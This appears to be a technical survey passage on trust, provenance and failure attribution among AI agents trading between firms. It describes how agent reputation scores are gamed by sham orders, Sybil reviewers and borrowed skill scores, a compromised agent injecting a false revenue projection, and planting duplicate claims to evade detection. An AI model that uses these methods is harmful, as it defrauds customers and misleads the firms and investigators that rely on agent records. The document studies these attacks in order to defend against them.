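An agent can also earn its reputation honestly on small jobs and then cheat on a large one. Suppose a broker fills 50 orders of €20 each, then takes €5,000 for the next order and delivers nothing. Its Beta score is (50 + 1)/(50 + 1 + 2), or about 0.96. It has delivered goods worth €1,000 and kept €5,000 for an order it never delivered, yet it still scores higher than the honest broker.

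The manufacturer can weight results by value, for example by counting every €100 as one result. The 50 small orders then add 10 to the good count, and the default adds 50 to the bad count.

| Record | Every order counts once | Weighted by value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 good orders of €20 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| The same, then a €5,000 default | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| The same, then a sham order of €50,000 from the broker's own agent | 0.96 | 0.91 |
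| 100 failed orders of €20 and one good order of €20,000 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

Weighting makes the default visible only after it has happened; just before, the broker's weighted score was still 0.92. Weighting also lets an agent repair a ruined score with one large sham order, or cheat every small customer as long as it satisfies one large one. It also requires reviewers to disclose what they paid.

To prevent the default itself, the manufacturer has to limit what the broker could gain by it. It could cap each order at twice the value of the largest one the broker has already filled. If the first order were worth €20, the broker would have to fill eight orders worth €5,100 in total before it could default on one worth €5,120. An honest newcomer would have to wait just as long for an order that large.

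### A separate score for each skill

A broker that reliably supplies screws may know little about precision bearings. If it has only one overall trust score, its record with screws will win it orders for bearings. Separate scores for each type of part avoid this, but each score is then based on fewer results. In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang (2026) studied when separate scores are worthwhile and how an attacker can exploit them.

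Their score for agent *i* on skill *k* can borrow results from other skills:

score(i, k) = Σⱼ Wₖⱼ nᵢⱼ oᵢⱼ / Σⱼ Wₖⱼ nᵢⱼ

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of results the agent has on skill *j*, oᵢⱼ is its average result on that skill, and Wₖⱼ is how much a result on skill *j* counts towards skill *k*. A skill's own results have a weight of 1. If all the other weights are 0, every skill has an independent score. If they are all 1, the agent has one overall score. A weight β between 0 and 1 lets related skills share some evidence.

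Xia and Wang first simulated 12 agents with four skills. They measured "regret", which is how much worse the chosen agent really is than the best one available, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the agents differed greatly and had one result per skill, borrowing from related skills gave a regret of 0.107, compared with 0.176 for independent scores. The advantage depended on three conditions:

- The agents have different strengths. Otherwise one overall score is good enough.
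- Each skill has few results. With plenty of results, independent scores work just as well.
- The skills are related. Borrowing from unrelated skills made the choices slightly worse.

They then analysed published results of 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use apps for tasks such as payments, notes and phone calls. The best agent overall completed 48.8% of 168 tasks. Choosing the best agent for each of seven apps raised the completion rate to 54.2%. The average score, which also gives credit for partly completed tasks, rose by 0.041.

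This gain is probably overstated. Xia and Wang used the same runs to pick the winners and to measure their success, so the result could not have been negative, and lucky runs alone would produce some gain. The gain was 0.059 to 0.089 in subsets with 9 to 12 tasks per app, but only 0.010 in a harder set with about 48. Xia and Wang attribute this pattern to how closely the skills were related, but luck would produce the same pattern because it matters less as results accumulate.

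The evidence for the attack is stronger because it follows from the formula. Suppose an agent has a perfect record in note-taking and has never tried a phone task. Its phone score consists only of borrowed results:

β × n × 1 / (β × n) = 1

Both β and *n* cancel out, so one successful note-taking task is enough for a perfect phone score, however little weight borrowed results have. When Xia and Wang added such an agent to the AppWorld data with β = 0.1, the system sent phone tasks to an agent that could not do them, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94. The attacker also distorted their test of whether separate scores are useful, lowering its result from +0.19 to −0.06, which would lead an operator to stop using them.

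Two of the four defences tested, capping the borrowed amount and estimating β from the data, did not help. A third, a detector, recognised the attacker every time but did not stop it. The fourth, an "evidence gate", reduced regret to zero by refusing to borrow for an agent that has no results of its own on the skill. An attacker can get past the gate by attempting one phone task and failing. After one such failure, the attacker needed 64 good note-taking results to win phone tasks again, and after two or more, even 64 were not enough.

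The gate has a weakness that is easier to exploit. If the attacker succeeds at a single easy phone task, the formula again gives it a perfect score, because the formula ignores how much evidence there is. Starting both counts at 1, as the Beta score does, would give the attacker 1.1/2.1, or 0.52, after one borrowed success, and 0.77 after 24. Xia and Wang did not include this change among their defences. Their study also covers only tasks that a program can check, so it provides little evidence about agents that customers rate.

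### Verified operators and deposits

All these attacks are easier when identities are free to create and cheating carries no later penalty. Designers have proposed tying reputation to something an attacker cannot easily replace.

If trust scores are attached to a verified operator, such as a legally registered firm, a broker can't escape its record by renaming its agent. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking each agent's responsible user, its code and an accountable identity on a ledger. Checking operators takes time and excludes those who can't or won't identify themselves. A determined operator can also escape its record by setting up another company.

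Friedman and Resnick describe a version that protects privacy. A trusted body checks each applicant's identity and issues one identifier per person for each market. It signs the identifier in encrypted form, so it never learns which identifier belongs to whom. In their model, this restores full cooperation except for mistakes. For firms, the trusted body would have to decide whether two subsidiaries count as one applicant.

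**Deposits.** A broker could pay a deposit that it forfeits if it cheats. This deters a €5,000 default only if the broker's expected loss exceeds €5,000. If customers can prove only 80% of defaults, the deposit must be more than €5,000/0.8 = €6,250. Each deposit must also cover only one order at a time, because otherwise the broker could accept ten large orders and default on all of them.

Deposits are the most direct defence against a large default, and they work even for an agent with no history. However, they favour firms with spare cash. Friedman and Resnick raise the same problem with entry fees, which can be too high for poor participants and still too low to deter rich ones. They add that a deposit, unlike a fee, needs an authority to decide whether someone has broken the rules.

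### Shared ledgers and the record of ERC-8004

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* that firms with no shared authority can use a ledger to store identities, ratings, deposits and payment conditions. Every firm can check the ledger, and no single firm can rewrite it. The broker could also take its record from one marketplace to another. Zhu and colleagues accept that a ledger cannot show whether an agent reasoned correctly or used true information.

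ERC-8004 puts this idea into practice with separate registries for identities, ratings and independent checks of agents' work. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. Xiong and colleagues collected everything in the identity and rating registries up to 13 May. They found no working version of the registry for independent checks, which is meant for high-value work.

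| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
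| Median cost of raising an agent's average above 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The registry's only rule against self-praise forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can avoid it by opening another account. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first money from the same source. Shared funding suggests coordination but does not prove it, since a platform might fund the accounts of unrelated users. The flagged ratings typically raised an agent's average by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

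The ERC-8004 specification warns against using the plain average and relies on other services to filter reviewers and calculate better scores. Xiong and colleagues reply that such services barely exist and would still depend on the same ratings. They recommend fixed scales, medians, proof of a real transaction, a limit on the influence of each funding source, and deposits that grow with a reviewer's influence, but they have not tested these changes together. The registries have kept growing, and *AgentValve* reports more than 550,000 registered identities on blockchain-based agent markets by October 2026.

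Little money depended on these scores in May. The median agent on Base had received about $0.70 in payments that Xiong and colleagues could attribute to it, though that was still 259 times the cost of manipulating its score. Such small sums also make stronger protection hard to afford, since *AgentValve* adds about $0.04 to $0.21 to an ordinary payment.

The main privacy objection is that anyone can read the ledger, which also allowed Xiong and colleagues to trace suspicious reviewers. If the manufacturer attached proof of payment to its ratings, competitors might work out which broker it uses, how often it orders and what it pays. The manufacturer could not remove this information later, because ERC-8004 marks withdrawn ratings but never deletes them.

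A ledger also does not settle disputes. If the pallet arrives four days late, the manufacturer may blame the broker, the broker may blame the carrier, and the carrier may say nobody was at the factory to receive it. The ledger can preserve all three statements without establishing which is true. *AgentValve* accepts the buyer's report, which gives a dishonest buyer power over the seller. An arbitrator would be fairer but would charge a fee and sometimes be wrong. If it wrongly took a €6,250 deposit on 2% of honest orders, the broker would lose an average of €125 per honest order, which might be more than its profit.

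## Recording where data came from and how agents changed it

A provenance graph links each output to the data, agents and steps that produced it. Suppose a pallet arrives four days late, and the manufacturer's log contains only the delivery date that the broker's agent promised. The graph lets someone trace that date back through the broker's records to the carrier's and find out whether the promise was reasonable.

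### A graph for one delivery date

Suppose the manufacturer orders the parts on 1 June and wants them within ten working days, by 15 June. The broker's agent asks the carrier's agent for a freight quote and then confirms delivery on 15 June.

The usual vocabulary for such graphs comes from W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium, which also publishes many of the web's technical standards. It has three kinds of node:

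- An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a message.
- An *activity* takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
- An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. The term covers people and firms as well as software, so the broker and the broker's AI agent are both agents in this sense.

In the standard's notation, the main statements about the delivery date are:

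| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| used(scheduling, timetable-v7) | The carrier's agent read version 7 of the carrier's timetable |
| wasGeneratedBy(quote, scheduling) | That step produced the freight quote |
| used(confirming, quote) | The broker's agent read the quote |
| used(confirming, request) | It also read the manufacturer's request |
| wasGeneratedBy(confirmation, confirming) | That step produced the order confirmation |
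| wasAssociatedWith(confirming, broker-agent) | The broker's agent was responsible for the step |
| actedOnBehalfOf(broker-agent, broker) | It was working for the broker |

An investigator can start at the confirmation and work back to the quote, the request and the timetable. If version 7 of the timetable contained a mistake, the carrier could follow the same links forward to find every quote that depended on it.

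The version number matters because an entity's fixed aspects cannot change, so if the carrier edits its timetable that afternoon, the edited timetable is a new entity. If the graph named only "the timetable", the investigator would look at the edited version, which the carrier's agent never read.

These statements do not establish that the date in the confirmation came from the quote. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and produced the painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. PROV has a separate relation for derivation, wasDerivedFrom, and lets whoever writes the record decide when it holds.

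The first two statements can only come from the carrier, and the others come from the broker. PROV lets each firm put its statements in a *bundle*, a named set with its own author and history. A reader can then see that the broker has no first-hand knowledge of the timetable.

### Prompts, memory and messages

"Confirming" is a single step in this graph. If an ordinary program had done it, an engineer could read the code to see how it chose the date, but with a language model the engineer needs the text that the model received. The graph therefore records each prompt, message, retrieved document and note from memory as an entity, and each model call, tool call and memory operation as an activity. An ordinary log often puts a tool call, its arguments and its result on one line. A provenance graph gives each its own node, so a later decision can link to the result alone.

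Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extended PROV in this way and built a working system:

1. When an agent's MCP server starts, the software creates a node with the agent's name and identifier.
2. A short addition to each tool's code records the tool's inputs and outputs every time it runs.
3. A wrapper around the language model records each prompt and response, along with the model's name, provider and settings.
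4. The software links each tool run to the model calls that informed it, and a central service combines all the records into one graph.

The team tried it on a workflow that imitates metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. For each layer, a physics model predicts the effect of several possible settings, another program scores them, and an agent running on GPT-4o picks one. The agent's choice becomes part of its input for the next layer, so one bad choice can affect all the later ones. With the graph, the team could retrieve the prompt and response behind a surprising choice, and trace a faulty choice back to the sensor readings and forward to every layer it affected.

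Souza and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary, and they give no figures for how complete the graph was or how much the recording slowed the work. The workflow ran on machines at several facilities, but one laboratory controlled them all and could send every record to a central service, which the three firms don't have. The system stored only a name and an identifier for each agent, so it would not record a change in the version of the broker's tools, although its data format can hold version details.

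### Reading, influence and support

A graph of this kind records what an agent read. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works published in June, separate this from two other relations that people often confuse with it:

- *Reading*: the software supplied the source to the step. An ordinary log is enough to establish this.
- *Influence*: the step would have turned out differently without the source. To establish this, someone usually has to run the step again with the source removed or changed.
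- *Support*: the source gives a good enough reason to believe the claim. A person or another model has to compare the two texts, using a standard of "good enough" chosen in advance.

Suppose the broker's model had these three texts in its input when it wrote "Delivery on 15 June":

| Text | Read? | Influenced the date? | Supports the date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's request: "We need the parts by 15 June" | Yes | Yes | No |
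| Carrier's quote: "Two to five working days after collection on 11 June" | Yes | Yes | No, it allows any working day from 15 to 18 June |
| Carrier's packing guide | Yes | No | No |

The broker could find out which inputs influenced the agent by rerunning the step with one input removed each time. Without the request, the agent might write "between 15 and 18 June", and without the quote it might give no date. Removing the packing guide would change nothing. These results would show that the agent turned the customer's deadline into a promise, using the earliest date that the quote allowed. The log alone could not show this, because it would contain the same three reads if the carrier had guaranteed 15 June and the agent had copied the date.

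A record can also support a claim by an agent that never read it. If the carrier's system listed a guaranteed slot for 15 June, that record would support the promise even if the broker's agent had never seen it.

A language model's output can vary between identical runs, so one changed answer in a rerun is weak evidence that the removed source mattered. If two sources would each have led to the same date, removing them one at a time makes both look irrelevant. Only the broker has the full input, so the manufacturer cannot do the reruns itself.

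An agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for a recorded link. If the confirmation ends with "date based on the carrier's quote", the log proves only that the model wrote those words. Wang and colleagues treat such citations, and any reasoning the model writes down, as the weakest kind of evidence about a link. Links that the software recorded itself are stronger evidence, while links that a person or model inferred afterwards are judgments. Wang and colleagues recommend scoring recorded and inferred links separately, because a single accuracy figure would mix judgments with facts that anyone can check against the log.

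Wang and colleagues recommend logging each step rather than every token, and spending money on the ability to rerun steps and on a consistent procedure for judging support. No amount of detail in a log establishes influence or support. Records of what an agent read still help narrow the search when something goes wrong, because a text that never reached the agent cannot have influenced it directly, but finding the actual cause takes further work.

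### How summaries and merged notes lose the source

Suppose that after this order, the broker's agent saves the note "This carrier delivers in two days" in its memory. A month later, it reads the note and promises another customer two-day delivery.

The log of the second order shows that the agent read the note, but the broker can use it to trace the order back to the quote only if the note links to the quote. Testing whether the quote influenced the order is also harder. Removing the note and rerunning the order tests only the note's influence. To test the quote's influence, the broker has to rerun the step that wrote the note, leaving out the quote, and then rerun the order with the new note.

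The summary also changed what the evidence supports. The note supports a two-day promise but the quote does not, because the summary shortened "two to five" to "two". Wang and colleagues describe this as derivation without support, meaning that the note's content came from the quote but the quote does not justify it.

Merging records causes another problem. If the agent condenses 30 past deliveries into "usually two days", removing any single record would probably leave the note unchanged. No single record supports "usually", although together they might. The graph can link the note to all 30 records the agent read, but those links do not show which deliveries mattered. If the carrier later corrects a record, the broker can find the note but cannot tell from the graph whether it is still right.

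Wang and colleagues propose storing each memory item with its source, time, author and history of changes, and marking whether it is a raw observation, an extracted fact or the agent's own inference. The memory systems they reviewed all keep at least some record of what they store and retrieve, but none fully handles conflicting memories or checks a memory against the evidence behind it. Tools that track information-flow labels do better on both counts, but they follow a memory's use only during one run, and their findings do not last beyond that session.

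### What benchmarks measure

No benchmark tests whether a system records all of this correctly. Wang and colleagues list 25 benchmark entries, and none covers the whole chain from sources and tool results, through memory and intermediate claims, to the final answer, its outside effects and any repair. Citation benchmarks label which sources support a claim, some security benchmarks label whether untrusted text influenced an action, and some failure benchmarks label which step was responsible. Each labels at most one of these relations, so a system could score well on one benchmark while recording the other relations incorrectly.

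To close this gap, researchers would have to publish runs that others can repeat, with the correct links marked, rather than just add more tasks of the same kind. The measures for scoring these runs are also unsettled. Measuring how complete a trace is requires knowing which events it left out, so the test has to run in a system that separately records everything. Accuracy is even harder to measure because one run can have several reasonable graphs. For example, two annotators might disagree about whether the packing guide is a source of the order confirmation. Wang and colleagues suggest accepting any graph from an agreed set, or giving less weight to links that annotators dispute, but they do not choose between these options.

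The survey's coverage is limited because the team started from 15 chosen works and followed citations. No independent second coder checked their ratings. A benchmark missing from their list may still exist, particularly in a field where 17 of the 71 works had not yet passed peer review.

### How to reveal later changes to a record

Even a complete graph is of little use to the manufacturer if the broker can edit it after the pallet is late. The broker might change the quote in its log from "two to five working days" to "two working days" and blame the carrier.

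A hash chain makes such an edit detectable. Each log entry *eᵢ* gets a hash that also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

If the quote is entry 40 and the broker edits it, h₄₀ changes, and so does every hash after it. However, a broker that controls the whole log can recalculate them all. The chain exposes the edit when someone else holds one of the later original hashes. For example, the broker could sign its latest hash every evening and send it to the manufacturer. After that, it could not produce an edited log that matched the hash, but it could still rewrite each day's entries before sending that evening's hash.

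Signatures protect individual messages. If the carrier signs its quote and the broker changes "two to five" to "two", the signature no longer matches the text. The carrier also cannot easily deny sending the quote, unless it can argue that someone stole its key.

In a long chain, checking one old entry can mean recalculating thousands of hashes. Many append-only logs therefore arrange the hashes in a tree. The log's keeper hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, is left. To prove that the quote is in a log of a million entries, the keeper supplies about 20 hashes, which the manufacturer uses to recalculate the root. Another short proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. Web browsers rely on such public logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates. A dishonest keeper could still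 show one log to the manufacturer and a different one to the carrier, so the two firms need to compare roots.

None of this guarantees that an entry is true. The carrier's agent could sign the statement "Pallet collected on 11 June" while the pallet was still in the warehouse. The signature would be valid, and the log would preserve the false statement unchanged.

A missing entry number reveals a deletion, but not an event that nobody logged, because that event never had a number. Suppose a more expensive carrier first offered the broker's agent guaranteed 15 June delivery, and the agent turned it down and recorded nothing. The broker's chain would still be intact. Messages between firms offer some protection, because the other carrier may have its own record of the enquiry, and an auditor who compared the two logs would notice the gap. Events inside a firm, such as a look-up in the broker's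 price list, have no second record.

Few developers seem to have adopted even these basic protections. Wang and colleagues found no reports of signed traces or of ways to detect later changes among the systems in their main comparison, but they relied on published descriptions, so some products may do more than is described. The InterSAGE design includes linked, signed records but remains untested. An ordinary editable log is adequate for a company debugging its own agent, but not for a reader who has a dispute with the company that keeps the log.

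### Joining the records of several firms

Suppose the manufacturer, the broker and the carrier all keep good records and want to connect them. Several practical difficulties arise at each handover.

**Identifiers.** The manufacturer's agent sends a trace identifier with its request, the broker's agent passes it on to the carrier, and each firm stores it with its own steps so that all three can search for it in a dispute. This works only if each firm passes the identifier on unchanged. The identifier is also just a label, so a firm could attach it to the wrong records by mistake or on purpose. Trace identifiers work poorly when one step serves several requests. If the carrier schedules one lorry for pallets from six customers, that step belongs to six traces. A provenance graph can link the step to all six requests, whereas a simple tree of calls allows each step only one parent.

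**Schemas.** The broker might store "delivery date: 15 June", while the carrier stores a time of arrival. The firms can translate both into PROV, which W3C designed for exchanging provenance between systems. The records then share a format, but the firms must agree separately on what the entries mean, such as whether the carrier's figure was a promise or a forecast, and whether it referred to the factory or the nearest depot. Wang and colleagues find that existing frameworks for agents record different things, and that few combine tool calls, memory, messages and claims in one schema.

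The manufacturer might keep its records for five years, the broker for one year and the carrier for 90 days. If the parts fail after six months, the carrier's part of the graph will already be gone, and nobody can recover a deleted record from its hash. The contract should require every firm to keep its records for at least as long as a customer can make a claim. Privacy law may also require the carrier to delete some details sooner, such as a driver's name. The firms can meet both requirements by putting only hashes in the append-only log and keeping the contents elsewhere, where the carrier can delete them without breaking the chain.

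**Trade secrets.** The broker's prompts may contain its purchase prices, its profit margin and details of other customers. Wang and colleagues warn that traces can also include passwords and confidential documents, and that removing sensitive material may remove what an auditor needs. For example, an instruction to promise whatever date the customer asks for would explain the late delivery, but the broker would have a strong incentive to call it a trade secret.

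### Three ways to share a record

The simplest arrangement is full sharing, in which each firm sends the others its whole graph, including prompts. The manufacturer could then see at once that the quote did not guarantee 15 June. But it would also see the broker's margin and the carrier's €450 charge, and thieves would have more copies to steal. Few competitors or trading partners would accept this.

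With hashed commitments, the firms exchange hashes now and reveal selected contents later:

1. The carrier's agent hashes each line of its quote together with a fresh random number, and signs the list of hashes.
2. It sends the quote, the random numbers and the signed list to the broker's agent.
3. The broker's agent forwards only the signed list to the manufacturer, along with the order confirmation.
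4. When the pallet arrives on 19 June, the broker or the carrier reveals the line about delivery times and its random number.
5. The manufacturer hashes the two together, finds the result in the list and checks the carrier's signature.

Without the random numbers, the manufacturer could guess a short line, such as the price, by hashing every likely value and seeing which one matched. Hashing each line separately lets the firms reveal the delivery time and keep the €450 private.

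In this case the revealed line reads "two to five working days after collection on 11 June". If the carrier collected the pallet that day, the pallet should have arrived by 18 June and was one day late. The other three days of delay arose because the broker's agent promised the earliest possible date. The broker might prefer not to reveal this line, but the carrier has the same quote and a good reason to show it. For records that only the broker holds, such as its prompts, the contract would need a clause counting any refusal to disclose against the broker.

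Under the third arrangement, a neutral keeper runs an append-only log for all three firms. It can store only the hashes, which gives everyone the same history and an independent timestamp for each entry. It can also store encrypted copies of the records, so that the broker can't delete them when a dispute begins. An arbitrator could hold the keys. Even a keeper that can't read the records learns which firms trade with each other and how often.

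| | Full sharing | Hashed commitments | Neutral keeper with encrypted copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What other firms see before a dispute | Everything | Hashes | Hashes |
| Can a firm destroy the evidence? | No, others have copies | Yes, if only that firm holds the contents | Not without the keeper's help |
| Main risk | Leaked trade secrets | A firm refuses to disclose | The keeper fails, colludes or suffers a break-in |

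Hashed commitments are probably enough for an order of €9,650, since they cost almost nothing and need no outside party. A neutral keeper makes more sense if one missing record could decide a large claim. All three arrangements preserve only what the firms wrote down, so none of them can correct a false entry or supply a missing one.

### The EU's record-keeping duty

The EU AI Act will require some operators to keep such records. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. Companies that provide or use these systems must keep the logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless another law requires something different.

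These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants or judging whether a person can repay a loan, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed both, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

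Buying machine parts is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the three firms would probably have no duty to log this order. A firm that did fall under the Act could meet Article 12 with an ordinary editable log, because the article does not require hashes, signatures or a format that other firms can read. The six-month minimum is also short for a dispute about goods, because a firm could already have deleted its logs if a part failed seven months after delivery.

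## Finding the source of a failure and repairing its effects

When a trade or an order goes wrong, investigators use the firms' records to look for the step that caused it. In the case that Ko and colleagues describe, a compromised financial agent at one firm alters a revenue projection, and a trading agent at another firm trades on it. Suppose last quarter's revenue was €39.6 million, the projection for next quarter should be €40 million, and the altered version is €42 million. The combined records might look like this:

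| Step | Firm | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reporting firm | The financial agent reads order data that support a projection of €40 million |
| 2 | Reporting firm | The same agent sends out a projection of €42 million |
| 3 | Trading firm | A research agent summarises the projection as "growth of 6%" |
| 4 | Trading firm | A checking agent, whose job is to question unusual figures, approves the summary |
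| 5 | Trading firm | The trading agent buys shares |
| 6 | Trading firm | Revenue turns out to be €40 million, and the shares lose €300,000 |

The reporting firm holds the first two rows and the trading firm holds the rest. The trading firm's log contains a plausible figure from an authenticated partner and a sensible reaction to it. The reporting firm's log contains a projection 5% higher than the orders justify, but no record of a loss.

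### How to diagnose a failed run

1. *Collect the traces.* The investigator puts both firms' events in one order, matching messages by their identifiers because the firms' clocks may disagree.
2. *Mark the first harmful departure.* The loss appears at step 6, but the first event that contradicts the evidence before it is step 2.
3. *Propose an agent and a step.* Here the proposal is the financial agent at step 2.
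4. *Replay the run with that step changed.* The investigator replaces €42 million with €40 million and runs everything after it again. If the trading agent no longer buys, the proposal gains support.

The third step depends on what counts as the cause. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success, which is step 2. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was responsible for catching the mistake and missed it, this paper attributes the failure to that agent, so the cause could be step 4. The first answer is more useful to the reporting firm, which has to repair its financial agent. The second is more useful to the trading firm, which can only repair its own checker.

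### Testing a suspected cause by replay

A counterfactual replay changes the suspected step and keeps everything before it the same. The earlier steps are easy to reproduce because the software can feed back the recorded messages without calling a model. The steps after the change have to be run again, and their results may differ from the original run for reasons unrelated to the change.

One reason is randomness. Suppose the trading agent buys in 60% of runs regardless of the projection. A single replay with the correct figure would still end without a purchase 40% of the time, and in those cases the investigator would wrongly blame the projection. A fair test needs many runs with each figure. If the agent bought in 18 of 20 runs with €42 million and in 4 of 20 with €40 million, the difference would be 70 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48 to 92. Even then,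 the investigator could not be sure that the projection caused this particular trade. Assuming the higher figure never deterred the agent from buying, about 4 in every 18 purchases made with it would also have happened with the lower one.

The model may also have changed since the failure. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, the replay tests a different agent. Outside services change too, so a news search run a month later returns different articles. The investigator can play back the recorded results, but if the corrected figure leads the agent to look up a different company, no recorded result exists. The replay also needs a simulated stock exchange so that the agent doesn't buy the shares again.

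Finding the source of a failure is also harder when different firms own the agents. The trading firm can replay the run from step 3 with a corrected figure to see whether the false projection mattered, but it cannot rerun step 2 to find out why the other firm's agent wrote €42 million.

Chen and colleagues measured how much replay helps to locate a failure when one team controls the whole system. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs by three agent systems, each with a full record and a working copy of the system. An agent that searched the record named the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. When it could also rerun the system from the suspected points, the figures rose to 66.7% and 33.3%. Replay tests only candidates that someone has already proposed, and adding it let the agent name the right step in just six more of the 220 runs.

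### Which input drove the decision

Replay also works within a single step. The trading agent's input at step 5 might contain the summary, news articles and old notes from memory, twelve texts in all. The trading firm could estimate the effect of each text by removing one at a time and running each version of the input 20 times. Including the unchanged input, this takes 13 × 20 = 260 model calls.

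Removing one text at a time hides the effect of duplicates, so an attacker could avoid detection by planting the same false claim in two texts. Testing every combination of twelve texts would reveal the duplication, but at 20 calls for each of the 2¹² combinations, it would take 81,920 calls. A common compromise is to estimate Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a text over all the orders in which the texts could be added. The investigator samples some of these orders at random. Sampling fewer orders takes fewer calls but makes the estimate less certain.

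Influence is also harder to measure along a longer chain. Suppose the false projection makes the research agent 50 percentage points more likely to write "strong growth", and that phrase makes the trading agent 50 points more likely to buy. If the projection reaches the trading agent only through the phrase, its effect on buying is 25 points. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many runs.

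Ko and colleagues consider three methods that avoid reruns, and conclude that each gives only partial insight:

- Influence functions estimate which *training* data most affected an output. The false projection arrived in the agent's input, long after training, so they answer a different question.
- Activation monitoring examines the model's internal values, but these mix information from all the inputs.
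- Asking the model to cite its sources is cheap, but an attacker may be able to manipulate the answer.

Ko and colleagues propose a fourth method, in which every agent leaves a hidden signature in its text by slightly favouring certain words. A decoder could then work out which agent wrote which part of a final report. The signature would have to survive rewording by later agents, which remains a problem. It also needs enough text to hold a pattern, and a one-character change, such as from 40 to 42, is too short. Ko and colleagues did not measure the accuracy or cost of any of these methods, so a firm has little basis for choosing between them.

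### Who&When and its successors

Because replays are expensive, most studies test whether a language model can find the faulty step by reading the record. The usual starting point is Who&When (2025), a set of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems in which experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step. In the original tests, the best method identified the agent in 53.5% of runs but the step in only 14.2%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that the agent is easier to identify, because a method can choose the wrong step and still be right about the agent.

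Several later methods do better by narrowing the search. *Scope Delineation Before Localization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) first finds the stretch of the run that contains the failure and then the step, and reports improvements in step accuracy of up to 24.27%. *AgenTracer* describes a small model trained on failures that its developers had labelled by replay or created by injecting faults. The model beat much larger commercial models on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

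Deng and colleagues report some of the highest scores of 2026 for their method, DeFA. It first builds a graph of which steps used the results of earlier ones. It then marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements, traces each one back to its sources and forward to its effects, and picks the decisive error. In one run, agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists, and they answered five instead of six. DeFA traced the wrong count back to an agent that had put *Wonder Woman 1984* in one top ten, although the retrieved table listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. The table was correct and the final answer only repeated the mistake, so DeFA identified the comparison as the decisive error, which matched the human label.

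The table compares DeFA with the simplest method, which gives the model the whole record in one prompt. Both used the model GLM-5.2.

| Benchmark | Single prompt: agent | Single prompt: step | DeFA: agent | DeFA: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 184 runs | 62.5% | 17.9% | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | 67.4% | 69.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |

DeFA still chose the wrong step in almost half of the Who&When runs. Its advantage over the single prompt also shrinks to 3.2 percentage points (71.7% against 68.5%) if an answer within three steps of the right one counts as correct. By the same measure, the single prompt scored higher with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 72.8% against DeFA's 69.0%. An engineer who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway may therefore gain little from the more elaborate method.

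Two other datasets from 2025 are TRAIL, which tests whether a method can find and classify errors that people have already marked in records, and MAST, which classifies whole runs. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), MAST identifies 14 types of failure in more than 1,600 records and shows that poor coordination and system design do as much harm as mistakes by individual models. This is a reason for caution about any method that must attribute a failure to one agent. If the trading firm never gave its checking agent access to past revenue figures, the fault lies in the design, and replacing the agent would not help.

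### Why some benchmark scores are too high

The scores on Who&When Pro are higher partly because its failures are artificial. *Who&When Pro* explains that the benchmark's software exactly replays the first part of a successful run and then injects an error. *ReCast* (2026) adds that the benchmark keeps only errors that turn success into failure. This gives 12,326 failures with a known cause and starting point. However, an injected error can leave traces that a natural one would not.

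Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, looked for such traces with a simple classifier that scores the words of each step separately and so cannot compare steps. The classifier found the faulty step in 95% of one agent system's runs and in all 311 of another's. In the second system, which plays a text game, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the injected error, so picking the last step with any reasoning identified the faulty step 99.7% of the time.

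Models can learn this shortcut. Two small models trained on the labels from the text game scored at least 99.7%, while GPT-4.1, without that training, scored 58.8%. When Xu and Gao added task-related reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, and GPT-4.1's fell by about 4. DeFA does not train on the labels, so this shortcut probably does not explain its scores, but injected errors may still be easier for it to find.

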